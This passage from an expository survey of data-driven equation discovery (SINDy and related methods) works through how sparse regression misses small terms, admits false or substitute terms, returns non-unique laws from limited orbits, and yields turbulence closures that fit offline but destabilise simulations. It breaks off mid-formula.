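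2xx′ + 2yy′ = (−0.2x² + 4xy) + (−4xy − 0.2y²) = −0.2(x² + y²)

The large terms cancel, turning the point around the origin without moving it closer, so the small terms alone determine how fast the motion dies out. A one-step check would barely reveal that the small terms are missing, because damping changes the distance by only 0.1% over 0.01 time units. Running the equations forward for one turn reveals a gap of 27%.

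A plot of accuracy against length can lead to this mistake. Going from two terms to four raises the fraction of variance explained from 0.9975 to 1, which looks like the flat part of the curve after the elbow. Random errors in the estimated rates make the gain harder to see. If the standard deviation of the errors is 5% of the standard deviation of the rates, the errors leave as much variance unexplained as the missing damping does, although a statistical test may still distinguish the two.

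A coefficient's size also depends on the units. Donovan and Su (2022) warn in *Equation Discovery from Data*, a tutorial on what SINDy can and can't do, that an unlucky choice of units can delete true terms or keep false ones. Suppose someone records the oscillator's y in units a hundred times larger and calls the new number Y. The second equation becomes Y′ = −0.02x − 0.1Y. The threshold of 0.05 that worked before now keeps the damping but deletes −0.02x, and the point can't circle without that term. Rescaling the library columns avoids this error but doesn't make the damping larger relative to the rotation.

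A search can miss viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid, in the same way. Pal, Bhowmick and Nagarajaiah (2024), in *Physics-Informed AI and ML-Based Sparse System Identification Algorithm for Discovery of PDE's*, tried to recover a two-dimensional form of the Navier–Stokes equation, the basic law of viscous flow, from simulated data with 10% noise. The equation has two terms for the flow carrying the fluid's spin along, with coefficients of 1, and two for viscosity, with coefficients of 0.01. After the initial sparse regression, some false terms had larger coefficients than the viscosity terms. Pal and colleagues report that thresholding alone would have kept two false terms and deleted the viscosity terms. Their method, which adds further steps, recovered all four true terms. In a few runs, though, the slope of the spin replaced its curvature, a true viscosity term, because that term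 contributed so little that either one fitted equally well.

### Terms that stand in for the true ones

Noise can put terms into a law that have nothing to do with the system. A ripple of height 0.001 and frequency 10 has a height of 0.01 in the first derivative and 10 in the fourth, so noise affects equations with high derivatives most. It can also add false terms to equations with only low derivatives. Pal and colleagues also tested the Burgers equation, a simple model of flow with only first and second derivatives in space. With 10% noise, four false terms survived the sparse regression, and three of them had larger coefficients than the true terms. The surviving terms weren't strongly correlated with one another, so noise was enough to produce the false ones.

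For a real data set, Donovan and Su turned to the numbers of snowshoe hare and Canada lynx furs sold to the Hudson's Bay Company, a common stand-in for the sizes of the two populations. Both rise and fall in cycles of about ten years. The usual textbook model is the Lotka–Volterra equations,

x′ = αx − βxy
y′ = δxy − γy

where x is the prey, y the predators, and the Greek letters are positive constants. The products xy represent predators meeting prey. Donovan and Su first simulated this model, took 1,000 noise-free samples, and gave SINDy a library of six terms: 1, x, y, x², xy and y². It returned the right four terms with coefficients within about 2%. Then they gave it the 91 yearly values from the fur records, with the same library, and got

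x′ = −6.28 + 0.132y
y′ = 13.81 − 0.469x

with x and y now standing for the two populations in thousands. This law also has four terms, and they are simpler than those of Lotka and Volterra. But neither population's growth depends on its own size, and nothing represents an encounter between hare and lynx. If both populations were zero, x would drop below zero at a rate of 6,280 animals a year. The equations describe a plain oscillator with a frequency of √(0.132 × 0.469), or 0.249 radians a year, which means a cycle of 25 years instead of ten. Donovan and Su plotted its predictions against the records and found a very poor match.

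To see why, Donovan and Su added noise to the simulated populations and spaced the samples further apart. SINDy went from finding the true law almost every time to almost never finding it. They estimate that the fur records are far noisier and sparser than the data on which SINDy still worked. The real animals may also follow a different law. Donovan and Su mention later versions of SINDy that recover something close to Lotka–Volterra from these records under certain assumptions.

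O'Brien (2024), in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics in the Presence of Library and System Uncertainty*, made the intrusion of noise easier to count. He added two columns of random numbers to the hare and lynx data, as if they were two more species. In one example SINDy returned

h′ = 0.165h − 0.554l + 0.077x₁ + 0.134x₂

for the hares h, where l is the lynx and x₁ and x₂ are the random columns. O'Brien ran ten trials at each of five sparsity settings. When the random columns had the same average and spread as the animal data, SINDy included between 13% and 26% of the possible false variables on average, depending on the setting. With random numbers of average 0 and standard deviation 1, his individual trials come to about half. Since the columns were random, no ecological story about them could be true, but a reader who saw only the equation might well invent one.

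Correlated candidates cause trouble because the regression cannot tell which of them deserves the credit. If two library terms have a correlation of ρ, the uncertainty in each one's coefficient grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.99 that is about seven. Pal and colleagues show the result for the Van der Pol oscillator, whose true law in their test is

u″ − 8u′ + 8u²u′ + u = 0

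They simulated 5,000 points, added 10% noise and gave the sparse regression about two dozen candidate terms. It kept five false ones. Two of these, u³ and u⁴u′, had coefficients comparable to those of the true terms, because over the oscillator's range u³ behaves much like u, and u⁴u′ much like u²u′. The results were worse for the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which describes waves on shallow water. Every pair of terms the regression kept had a correlation above 0.85. The true coefficients were 6 and 1, but neither was estimated above 0.3, because the false terms accounted for part of their effect. Selecting terms by coefficient size would have discarded the correct ones.

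A missing term can do this even without noise. When Schmidt and Lipson removed sine and cosine from the building blocks, their program could no longer write the pendulum's energy law as ω² − 19.6cosθ. It returned

ω² + 9.7108θ² − 0.7042θ⁴

Apart from a constant, the standard series for the cosine begins 9.8θ² − 0.817θ⁴. The fitted θ² coefficient agrees within 1%, but the θ⁴ coefficient is 14% too small because it also compensates for the later terms. Donovan and Su likewise found that a polynomial fit to a more complicated predator–prey model differed from that model's truncated series. The θ⁴ term is there only because the cosine is missing, though a reader might look for a separate physical effect behind it.

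Donovan and Su's simulated planet gives a clearer view of how a substitute gets in. Let r be the planet's distance from its star and ρ its speed towards or away from it. In convenient units the true law is ρ′ = 1/r³ − 1/r². From clean data and a library of plain polynomials, SINDy returned

ρ′ = 1.947 − 1.355r − 3.017ρ² + 0.159r²

The true law has no ρ² in it. However, a planet's energy is constant, and on this orbit, which runs between r = 2/3 and r = 2, that means

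ρ² = 2/r − 1/r² − 0.75

So the ρ² column contains the 1/r² that the library lacks. The substitute works well on the orbit itself. At the nearest point the formula gives ρ′ as 1.114, where the true value is 1.125, and at the farthest point it gives −0.127, where the true value is −0.125. But the small errors add up, and the orbit drifted when Donovan and Su ran the equations forward. On a circular orbit at r = 1, where ρ is zero and should stay zero, the formula would push the planet outwards.

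Once they added powers of 1/r to the library, SINDy found the true law almost exactly. They ask how anyone would have known to add them, and answer that they knew only because they already had the solution. Even the better library did not always settle the matter. In a simulation with two planets, SINDy had 1/r² available for the first planet's angular speed θ′, which is exactly 1/r², and still returned

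θ′ = −0.749 − 0.998ρ² + 1.999/r

Donovan and Su count this law as a failure, though they note that it reproduces the motion well. The law is the energy equation again, rearranged to give 1/r². It equals the true law on this orbit, so more measurements of the same orbit could not show which of the two is true.

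## When do the data allow more than one sparse law?

Donovan and Su could not separate their two planetary laws because they had data from only one orbit. An oscillator with a slightly unusual law makes the problem easier to follow:

x′ = y(x² + y²)
y′ = −x(x² + y²)

x² + y² changes at the rate 2xx′ + 2yy′, and these two terms cancel, so every orbit is a circle around the origin. On a circle of radius r, the law becomes x′ = r²y and y′ = −r²x, so the point moves around the circle at r² radians per unit of time.

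Suppose all the data come from the circle of radius 1. There x² + y² equals 1, and the motion also obeys

x′ = y
y′ = −x

exactly. This false law has one term in each equation, while the true law has two once the brackets are multiplied out (x′ = x²y + y³). A search that prefers the shorter of two equally accurate formulas will return the false one, with an explained variance of 1. At radius 2 the true motion is four times faster and completes a turn in 1.57 time units, but the short law still predicts 6.28.

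These two laws are not the only candidates. For any number s,

x′ = (1 − s)y + s(x²y + y³)

fits the unit circle perfectly. Some least-squares routines break such ties by choosing the smallest coefficients, and here they would return 0.667y + 0.333x²y + 0.333y³. A SINDy threshold of 0.05 would keep all three terms. A threshold of 0.5 would delete the last two, and the refit would give x′ = y. The user's threshold decides which law comes out, and the data play no part in it.

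More samples of the same circle can't help, even without noise, because every point on it satisfies y = x²y + y³. Holding back part of the orbit as test data doesn't help either. A second orbit with a different radius does. If the candidate law is x′ = ay + b(x²y + y³), fitting an orbit of radius r requires a + br² = r². Radius 1 gives a + b = 1 and radius 2 gives a + 4b = 4, and the only solution is a = 0 and b = 1, the true law.

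### One wave, two equations

Rudy, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations*, met this problem when they extended SINDy to equations with derivatives in space. One of their tests was the Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation for shallow water,

u_t + 6uu_x + u_xxx = 0

where u is the height of the wave and the subscripts stand for derivatives in time and space. One of its solutions is a soliton, a single hump that travels without changing shape:

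u = (c/2) sech²(½√c (x − ct))

Here sech is a bell-shaped function with a peak of 1. The wave moves at speed c and its height is c/2, so taller waves travel faster.

Anything that moves at speed c without changing shape also obeys the one-way wave equation, u_t + cu_x = 0. To check both equations, write the soliton as f(z) with z = x − ct. Then u_t = −cf′ and u_x = f′, and the one-way equation becomes −cf′ + cf′ = 0, whatever the shape. The KdV equation does depend on the shape. Differentiating the formula for the soliton twice gives f″ = cf − 3f², and once more gives f‴ = cf′ − 6ff′. Substituting these,

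u_t + 6uu_x + u_xxx = −cf′ + 6ff′ + (cf′ − 6ff′) = 0

A single soliton solves both the Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation and a one-way wave equation. Rudy and colleagues point out that sparse regression will choose the one-way equation because it is shorter, and their program did so. *Discover governing differential equations from evolving systems* (2023) describes the same test with one soliton of speed 5 and another of speed 1. Fitting each wave separately gave a one-way equation with a different coefficient. The coefficient is a property of the particular wave rather than a constant of nature, much as the 1 in Kepler's third law is specific to the Sun.

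Only one law of this form fits both waves. If the candidate is u_t = −αu_x − βuu_x − γu_xxx, then on a soliton of speed c, matching the f′ terms gives α + γc = c, and matching the ff′ terms gives β = 6γ. With speeds 1 and 4, the first condition becomes α + γ = 1 and α + 4γ = 4, the same pair of equations as for the oscillator. The solution is α = 0, γ = 1 and β = 6, which is KdV. Rudy and colleagues recovered the right terms from solitons of two heights, and report coefficient errors of about 1% on clean data and 7% with 1% noise.

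Later benchmarks often include the second wave from the start. *Mesh-free sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics* (2025) uses two humps of different heights and a library of 12 terms. Its method found the equation in every run with 2,000 samples and 1% noise, and in half the runs with 500 samples and 5% noise. These tests measure how well a method works with noise and little data, but not whether its user would notice that more than one equation fits equally well. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, object that Rudy and colleagues could resolve the ambiguity only because they already knew which equation they wanted.

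In *Rediscovering shallow water equations from experimental data*, Heinrich, Seth and colleagues (2025) searched for equations using video of solitons in a simple flume. Two very different methods, one of them a version of SINDy, returned the same close relative of the KdV equation with similar coefficients. Heinrich and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the equation is inherent in the data. But it is weak evidence that no other sparse law fits equally well, since two methods that both favour short formulas can agree on the same wrong one. They also ran the equations forward and compared the results with experiments they had not used in the search, which is a better check.

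### When is a law unique?

Scholl and colleagues turned the soliton problem into a general definition. Let g be the list of quantities that may appear in the law, such as u, u_x, u_xx and u_xxx, and let V be a class of allowed functions, such as all polynomials. The solution u determines its equation within V if exactly one function F in V satisfies u_t = F(g) at every point of the data.

Their test for this rests on a subtraction. Suppose F and G both fit. Then

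F(g) − G(g) = u_t − u_t = 0

so the difference H = F − G is zero on all the data. If the only function in V that is zero on all the data is the zero function, then F and G are the same and the law is unique. Conversely, if some other function H in V is zero on all the data, then F + H fits exactly as well as F. To look for rival laws, it is therefore enough to look for a non-zero H that vanishes on the data. For the unit circle one such H is y − x²y − y³, and for the soliton one is u_xxx − cu_x + 6uu_x.

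The conditions this places on the data depend on V. The table lists the conditions that Scholl and colleagues proved, with the unit circle and g = (x, y) as an example.

| Laws allowed | The data determine the law if | Unit circle |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | no quantity in g is a linear combination of the others | unique |
| Polynomial | no non-zero polynomial vanishes on the data | not unique: x² + y² − 1 vanishes |
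| Analytic | no non-zero analytic function vanishes on the data | not unique, for the same reason |
| Smooth, or only continuous | the values of g come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values | not unique |

Analytic functions, such as polynomials, sines and exponentials, equal their Taylor series around each point. If the values of g fill some volume, the data allow only one analytic law, though this condition is not necessary for uniqueness. Smooth functions are much harder to determine, because adding a small bump in any gap in the data doesn't change the fit. Scholl and colleagues conclude that researchers can rarely expect uniqueness in such a large class, and recommend working with smaller ones.

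When the class of candidate laws is small, only one may fit the data, and it can still be false. A uniqueness result supports a law only if the true law belongs to the class. The only linear law that fits the unit circle is x′ = y and y′ = −x, which is false. Likewise, Scholl and colleagues found numerically that the one-way wave equation is the only linear equation in u, u_x, u_xx and u_xxx that the soliton solves.

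Enlarging the class of candidate equations can also create a tie. The function u = sin(x + t) solves u_t = u_x, and no other linear equation in u and u_x. But u² + u_x² always equals 1 for this function, so if polynomial terms are allowed, u also solves u_t = u_x + u² + u_x² − 1. Similarly, a single soliton of any speed satisfies u_x² = uu_xx + u³. If the library contains these three terms, separate recordings of solitons at any number of speeds fit both KdV and a rival equation, KdV with u_x² − uu_xx − u³ added. Two solitons in the same water would break the tie. The rival is three terms longer, so choosing the shorter equation would happen to give the right answer.

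### A rank test for ties

One can check for ties numerically with SINDy's table Θ, which has one column per candidate term. A tie means that Θv = 0 for some non-zero list of weights v. The smallest singular value of Θ is the smallest length of Θv over all v of length 1, so it is zero exactly when there is a tie.

Errors in the estimated derivatives can hide the fact that more than one law fits. Scholl and colleagues show this with u = e^(x−3t), sampled without noise at 60,000 points. Here u_x equals u, so u_t = −3u_x and u_t = −3u are both correct. But with a standard second-order formula for the derivatives, the smallest singular value of the matrix of candidate terms was 10 instead of zero, so its columns looked independent. Their improved test repeats the calculation with increasingly accurate derivative formulas. If the columns are dependent, the smallest singular value should fall exponentially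 towards zero, and in this example it did.

For a soliton of speed 1, the value did not fall towards zero with only the four linear terms. It did after all products of two quantities were added, which correctly showed that the one-way equation is not the only one that fits the data. The test can be used without knowing the KdV equation in advance, as long as the library is large enough to contain the relation.

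Their other test uses the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the quantities in g change with t and x. If, at even one point, its rank equals the number of quantities, the values of g fill some volume and the law is unique among analytic functions. The rank can only be this high when there are no more quantities than independent variables, so the test cannot show uniqueness for the soliton, which has four quantities in two variables. It can for u = (x + bt)e^(at) with the two quantities u and u_x. The rank was full at every point they checked, so u_t = au + bu_x is the only analytic law in u and u_x. If the library also includes u_xx, which is always zero for this function, the law is no longer unique because any multiple of u_xx can be added to it.

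For u = 1/(x + t), which solves both u_t = u_x and u_t = −u², the smallest singular value of the Jacobian dropped from around 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹² when the derivatives were more accurate. A low-rank Jacobian does not usually prove that more than one law fits, but it does for algebraic functions such as this one.

All of these experiments used noise-free data, and Scholl and colleagues list sensitivity to noise as a limitation of their tests. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (2024) extends the theory to noisy measurements and derives thresholds for deciding when a law is unique.

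### How much of the space must an orbit visit?

If a system has a conserved quantity, more than one analytic law always fits the data. Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) prove this by construction in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* If a quantity G keeps the value c₁ along an orbit, then G − c₁ vanishes on that orbit, so adding any multiple of it to the law doesn't change the fit there. With more orbits, the product (G − c₁)(G − c₂)… vanishes on all of them and can be added in the same way, so no finite number of orbits is enough to determine the law.

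The two-orbit solution for the oscillator assumed a library of limited degree, so it does not contradict this. For radii 1 and 2, the product is (r² − 1)(r² − 4), which contains fourth powers, so a library that stops at the third degree cannot express it. In a fifth-degree library, the two orbits also fit a law in which the point turns at (r⁴ + 4)/5 radians per unit of time instead of r². Both formulas give 1 at radius 1 and 4 at radius 2. At radius 3, the true law gives 9 and the rival gives 17, so an orbit there would rule the rival out. The rival has four terms in each equation and the true law has only two, so sparsity here favours the true law.

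A single orbit can also determine the law if it covers enough of the state space. For example, an orbit of the chaotic Lorenz system settles onto a set of dimension about 2.06. A non-zero analytic function of three variables can vanish only on a set of dimension 2 or less. Shumaylov and colleagues used this to prove that one orbit determines the Lorenz law among all analytic laws. They suggest that the many chaotic systems in benchmarks have hidden how often more than one law fits the data from other systems.

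Data can determine an analytic law even when the system is not chaotic. Shumaylov and colleagues give the example of a damped oscillator, whose path spirals inwards through ever smaller radii, and show that this spiral determines the law. Damping likewise lets one run sample many radii in SINDy's original example. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) therefore overstates Shumaylov and colleagues' result for analytic laws when it summarises it as showing that equations are, in general, discoverable only when the system is chaotic.

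Prior knowledge can replace extra orbits, but it has to be specific. Knowing that the energy is constant doesn't determine the law of the undamped oscillator, because a point can move around the same circles with its speed depending on the radius in any way. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that one orbit is enough if the researcher also knows a relation between speed and radius, but that relation is already most of the law.

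Sparse laws can be harder to determine than dense ones. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025), in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, study systems of the form x′ = Ax, where x is a list of n quantities and A is a table of coefficients. A well-known theorem holds that one noise-free run determines almost every such system. Casolo and colleagues show that this is true for dense tables but not for sparse ones. If each entry of A is zero with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that no single run can determine the system is at least

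1 − (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ − npⁿ(1 − pⁿ)ⁿ⁻¹

With ten quantities, this is 29% when 80% of the entries are zero on average, and 91% when 90% are.

The formula gives the probability that at least two rows of A are all zeros, so that at least two quantities never change. Suppose that x₁ stays at 3 and x₂ at 6 throughout a run. Then x₃′ = x₁ and x₃′ = 0.5x₂ fit equally well, and both have one term, so sparsity does not distinguish them. A second run starting with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 7 would distinguish them, because the first law predicts x₃′ = 3 and the second predicts 3.5. Casolo and colleagues also tested current estimation methods on sparse systems, and the methods reproduced the observed paths well but got the coefficients wrong.

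### Near ties

In an exact tie, some combination of library columns is zero on all the data, so better instruments cannot help determine the law. In a near tie, the combination is small but not zero. Clean data can then determine the law in principle, but a little noise is enough to hide the difference between the candidates.

For the oscillator, the coefficient b estimated from two orbits is the difference between their turning speeds divided by the difference between their squared radii. If each speed has a typical error of 0.01, the error in b is about 0.005 for radii of 1 and 2, but about 0.7 for radii of 1 and 1.01. With the closer radii, the true law, where b is 1, is hard to distinguish from the short law, where b is 0. Pal and colleagues ran into a similar near tie with the KdV equation, where all the surviving terms were strongly correlated.

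Mutual coherence is a simple measure of the risk. Scale every column of Θ to length 1 and take the inner product of each pair, which is 0 for columns at right angles and ±1 for columns that are multiples of each other. The coherence μ is the largest of these in absolute value. It gives a guarantee through the same subtraction that Scholl and colleagues used. If two laws with at most s terms each both fit, their difference has at most 2s terms and vanishes on the data. Let vₖ be the largest weight in that difference. Taking the inner product of the whole sum with column k shows that the other columns must cancel vₖ. There are at most 2s − 1 of them, each with a weight no larger than vₖ and an overlap no larger than μ, so they can manage this only if

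(2s − 1)μ ≥ 1

When μ is below 1/(2s − 1), the data allow at most one law with s or fewer terms. The limit is 1/3 for laws with two terms and 1/5 for laws with three.

Polynomial libraries rarely come close to meeting the guarantee's condition on inner products between pairs of columns. On evenly spaced samples of the unit circle, the normalized columns for y and y³ have an inner product of 0.95. The guarantee then covers only laws with one term, and the only one-term law that fits is the false x′ = y. Comparing pairs of columns would also miss the exact dependence y = x²y + y³ on the circle, because no two of the ten terms up to third degree are multiples of each other.

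The restricted isometry property looks at larger groups of columns. It requires that, for every list of weights v with at most 2s non-zero entries,

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Θv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for some δ below 1. Every small group of columns is then at least roughly orthogonal, more so as δ approaches 0. If two s-term laws both fit exactly, their difference v gives Θv = 0, and the left-hand inequality forces v to be zero. The property also covers near ties. If the predictions of two s-term laws differ by no more than ε in length, their coefficients differ by at most ε/√(1 − δ). With δ = 0.5 that is 1.4ε, and with δ = 0.9999 it is 100ε. (For a fixed dictionary, the same property makes the sparse codes of an SAE unique, though it leaves open whether another training run would learn the same dictionary.)

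Large tables of independent random numbers usually have this property, but the columns of a SINDy library may not, because they are products of the same few measurements. Checking for it also takes a lot of computation. For three-term laws from a library of 3,003 terms, it means examining about 10¹⁸ groups of six columns. Computing coherence means comparing only about 4.5 million pairs, so people use it despite its weaker guarantee.

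Correlated columns are common in practice, as *Ensemble-SINDy* notes for partial differential equations. Rudy and colleagues penalize each extra term more heavily when the columns of Θ are nearly dependent, which protects against spurious terms. However, this also strengthens the preference for short laws exactly where several laws fit the data equally well, and for a single soliton it pushes the search further towards the wrong equation.

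### Choosing where to start

Collecting data from different initial conditions is the most direct way to break ties between laws, and the rank test can help to choose those conditions. The weights v that make Θv zero or very small define a combination of terms that the data constrain little or not at all. On the unit circle, this combination is y(1 − x² − y²), which is zero at radius 1 and grows quickly outside it, so the next experiment should start well away from that circle. Casolo and colleagues note that a researcher who can choose the initial conditions of a linear system can always determine the whole law.

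To break the tie, the new run has to change a quantity that stayed constant in the first. Starting a soliton further along the channel changes the initial condition, but the laws still fit equally well if its height is the same. Restarting the oscillator elsewhere on the same circle doesn't help either. For Donovan and Su's planet, the quantity to change is the energy. Their substitute law contained the constant −0.749, which is close to twice the planet's energy on that orbit, so an orbit with a different energy would need a different constant.

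Researchers often cannot rerun a system from different starting conditions, as with the hare and lynx populations in the Hudson's Bay records. In such cases it is more honest to report all the laws that fit. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) gives a formula for every linear system consistent with a single experiment, with or without an outside input, and identifies the part that all these systems share. A standard identification program returns only one of them, often without warning that others exist.

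## Why do accurate sparse equations fail outside their data?

The formula x − x³/6 approximates sin x well near zero. It gives 0.833 at x = 1, where the sine is 0.841, but −1.5 at x = 3, where the sine is 0.14. The formula is the start of the sine's Taylor series, which builds a function from its derivatives at a single point. The next term, x⁵/120, hardly matters when x is small, but it is 243 times larger at x = 3 than at x = 1. Adding it reduces the error at x = 3, where the formula then gives 0.525, but the new formula still fails further out. At x = 6 it gives 34.8, while the sine is −0.28.

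Sparse regression on a narrow range of data often finds a local expansion of the true equation. With clean values of sin x between −1 and 1, a least-squares fit on x and x³ gives 0.998x − 0.158x³. Its error is at most about 0.001 in that range, so testing it on held-back points from the same range would not reveal the problem. At x = 3 it gives −1.26, while sin x is 0.14.

### What a turbulence closure does

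The best-studied example of such an expansion comes from turbulence. A simulation of the ocean or the atmosphere divides it into grid cells and stores one velocity for each cell. This leaves out eddies smaller than a cell, although they affect the larger flow. A closure is a formula that estimates their effect from the velocities on the grid.

Simulations need closures because the equations of fluid motion contain products of velocities, and the average of a product differs from the product of the averages. If the velocity rises evenly from 1 to 3 across a cell, the average velocity is 2, and its square is 4, but the average of the squared velocity is 4.33. Researchers call the missing 0.33 the subgrid stress. In two dimensions, with velocities u and v, it has three components, one each for u², uv and v².

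To find a closure from data, researchers run an expensive simulation on a fine grid, average it over coarse cells and record the true stress in each one. They then use sparse regression to search for a formula for the stress in terms of the averaged velocities and their derivatives.

Zanna and Bolton (2020), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of Ocean Mesoscale Closures*, did this for a simplified ocean, going from a grid of 3.75 km to one of 30 km. Their method resembles SINDy, except that it drops the terms with the most uncertain coefficients instead of the smallest ones. They predicted the two components of the force that results from the stress. Three terms for each component explained 55.6% and 50.6% of the variance in held-back data, and six more would have raised this to as much as 80%. When they put the three-term formula into an ocean model with a 30 km grid, the simulation became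 numerically unstable. It ran after they multiplied the formula's output by 0.5, a number they found by trial and error.

Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, extended this work to two-dimensional turbulence and to convection between a warm and a cold plate. They used a library of 546 terms for the stress. As they loosened the sparsity setting, the correlation with the true stress jumped to above 0.8 or 0.9 with one or two terms, and then rose slowly as many more terms came in. At the elbow of this curve, the closure for turbulence was

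τ_xx = (Δ²/12) [(∂u/∂x)² + (∂u/∂y)²]

with matching formulas for the other two components. Here u is the averaged velocity in the x direction and Δ is the width of the averaging. The fitted constants were close to 1/12, typically between 1/11 and 1/12. The correlation with the true stress was about 0.99. Yet every simulation that used this closure blew up, in all six flows and at every grid size they tried.

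### Offline and online tests

A correlation with stored data is an offline test. The closure receives averaged velocities from the fine simulation, and researchers compare its output with the recorded stress. In an online test, the closure runs inside the coarse simulation, so its output at one step changes the velocities it receives at the next. (Interpretability researchers do something similar when they substitute an SAE's reconstruction for a network's real activations and let the network continue.)

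Frezat, Fablet and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-free online learning of subgrid-scale dynamics with neural emulators*, write the coarse simulation as

y′ = g(y) + M(y)

where y is the coarse state, g is the part of the equations that the grid can handle and M is the closure. Offline training makes M(y) match the recorded stress term at each stored y. Online training solves the whole equation over several time steps and makes the resulting path match the true one. An offline score therefore contains no information about what happens after the closure's own errors have altered the flow. The damped oscillator had the same weakness, since an error of 0.1% per step grew to 27% over one turn.

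Frezat and colleagues report that online training usually gives more stable simulations. It is also harder, because it needs the derivatives of the whole simulation program, which most climate codes can't compute. Frezat and colleagues therefore train a neural network to imitate the program and differentiate the network instead.

### Why the closure is a Taylor term

One can derive Jakhar and colleagues' closure without any turbulence data. Take a cell of width Δ and approximate the velocity inside it by a straight line, u + sr, where u is the velocity at the centre, s is the slope and r is the distance from the centre. The average velocity is u. The average of the square is

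u² + s² × (average of r²) = u² + s²Δ²/12

because r² averages Δ²/12 over a cell that runs from −Δ/2 to Δ/2. Subtracting the squared average leaves a stress of s²Δ²/12. In the earlier example, the velocity rises by 2 across the cell, so sΔ = 2 and the stress is 4/12, or 0.33. Letting the line curve adds the same amount to both averages at this order, so the answer doesn't change.

Fluid researchers have known this formula since the 1970s as the nonlinear gradient model. Its derivation applies to the averaged product of any two quantities, even random ones, which is why the regression kept returning the same constants for flows with different stirring and viscosity. Such agreement would normally be good evidence for a physical law, but here it results from the averaging itself.

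Jakhar and colleagues also tried averaging with a filter that removes all waves shorter than a cutoff, for which the Taylor argument does not hold. The regression found no usable closure, and the correlation stayed below 0.4. They conclude that a search scored on squared error will keep finding the leading Taylor term, because this term makes up most of the stress. *Towards bridging the gap between data-driven and theoretical turbulence closures* (2026) found the same term again, as the leading term of a new ocean closure.

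The formula is accurate about the stress, but it leaves out the exchange of energy between large and small eddies. To see this, write a for ∂u/∂x, b for ∂u/∂y and c for ∂v/∂x. The fluid can't be compressed, so ∂v/∂y must be −a. Without the common factor Δ²/12, the closure gives

τ_xx = a² + b²
τ_xy = ac − ab
τ_yy = a² + c²

The energy that passes from the large eddies to the small ones at each point is

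P = −[aτ_xx + (b + c)τ_xy − aτ_yy]

The first and last terms in the bracket sum to ab² − ac², and the middle term is ac² − ab². They cancel, so P is zero everywhere and at all times for any two-dimensional flow. In the real flow, energy moves from large eddies to small ones in some places and from small to large in others.

Jakhar and colleagues call this the likely reason for the instability. The explanation is incomplete, because their convection runs, where they averaged in one direction only, also blew up even though the closure did transfer kinetic energy. For those runs, they point to potential energy returning from small scales to large ones. The closure predicted this transfer poorly, with a correlation as low as 0.15 in one case.

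They also warn against blaming the squared-error score alone. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a neural network trained with nearly the same score had a correlation above 0.95 with the true stress, and simulations using it ran stably. The Smagorinsky closure, a standard formula from 1963 that treats small eddies as extra friction, has a correlation below 0.5, yet simulations also run stably with it. So offline correlation is a poor guide to whether a simulation will be stable.

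### A criterion that moves the elbow

Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025) returned to the problem in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure* with 930 candidate terms, including derivatives up to the eighth order and terms that depend on how the flow has been changing. They kept the regression method but changed the criterion for choosing a point on the accuracy curve, so that a closure had to match the energy transfer in both directions as well as the stress.

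On the old curve, the elbow was at the leading Taylor term. On the new one, this closure scores badly because its energy transfer is zero. The curve keeps rising until another term enters, and the elbow moves there. Written for one dimension, the closure at the new elbow is

τ = (Δ²/12)(∂u/∂x)² + (Δ⁴/288)(∂²u/∂x²)²

The added term is the next one in the Taylor series. Its peak is only about 2.6% of the first term's peak for a wave eight times as long as the averaging width, but in two dimensions all of the closure's energy transfer depends on it.

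| Closure | Correlation with the true stress | Energy transfer | In a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smagorinsky | below 0.5 | only from large to small, and too much | stable, but misses extremes |
| Leading Taylor term | about 0.99 | none | unstable in every run |
| Two Taylor terms | about 0.99 | about 62% of the true amount | stable on a fine enough grid |
| Three Taylor terms | about 0.99 | about 78% | much the same as with two |

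A grid is fine enough if it captures more than 80% of the flow's enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid is spinning. On such grids, the two-term closure also reproduced the rare, very strong vortices that correspond to extreme weather in these simple models. Jakhar and colleagues compare this condition to a similar rule of thumb for three-dimensional simulations, but it still limits the closure's usefulness because people need closures most on coarse grids.

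Researchers can compute the energy transfer from stored data, so the new criterion is still an offline test. But they knew to include it because the earlier closure had failed online and they had looked for the cause. The stress data alone gave them no reason to check energy transfer.

Ugliotti, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed data-driven inference of an interpretable equivariant LES model*, found the extra term without an energy criterion, although Jakhar and colleagues say it appears only when the search takes energy transfer into account. They subtracted the leading term from the true stress and ran the regression again on the remainder, which reliably gave the second term with the same constant. A single regression on the whole stress had found it only occasionally. As the averaging width shrinks, the second term becomes small compared with the first, and numerical errors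 hide it. Checking the remainder takes little extra work and needs no theory of turbulence, but it can't show which of the small terms matters for stability.

Both terms contain Δ explicitly, so a user who changes the grid can change the closure to match. *Gradient-Aware AI Agents for Autonomous Turbulence Model Discovery via Differentiable CFD* (2026) compares three closures fitted on a 64 by 64 grid. All three stayed close to a fine-grid reference when the researchers stirred the fluid with a different strength, but they differed more from the reference when the grid changed to 32 or 128 cells a side. The Smagorinsky closure did best because its formula scales with the grid spacing. Another closure did worse because its cutoff length was fixed for the original grid.

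### New states

The turbulence closure failed because it was coupled to a larger system. Offline, it was accurate even for flows with different stirring and viscosity. An equation can also fail on its own if it is applied to states that its data did not cover, as in the sine example and the oscillator whose law looked simpler on a single circle.

Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems*, give a case with numbers. They simulated how bacteria adapt when their food suddenly improves. The model has three equations, which share the rate

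λ = 10.04 φψ/(ψ + k)

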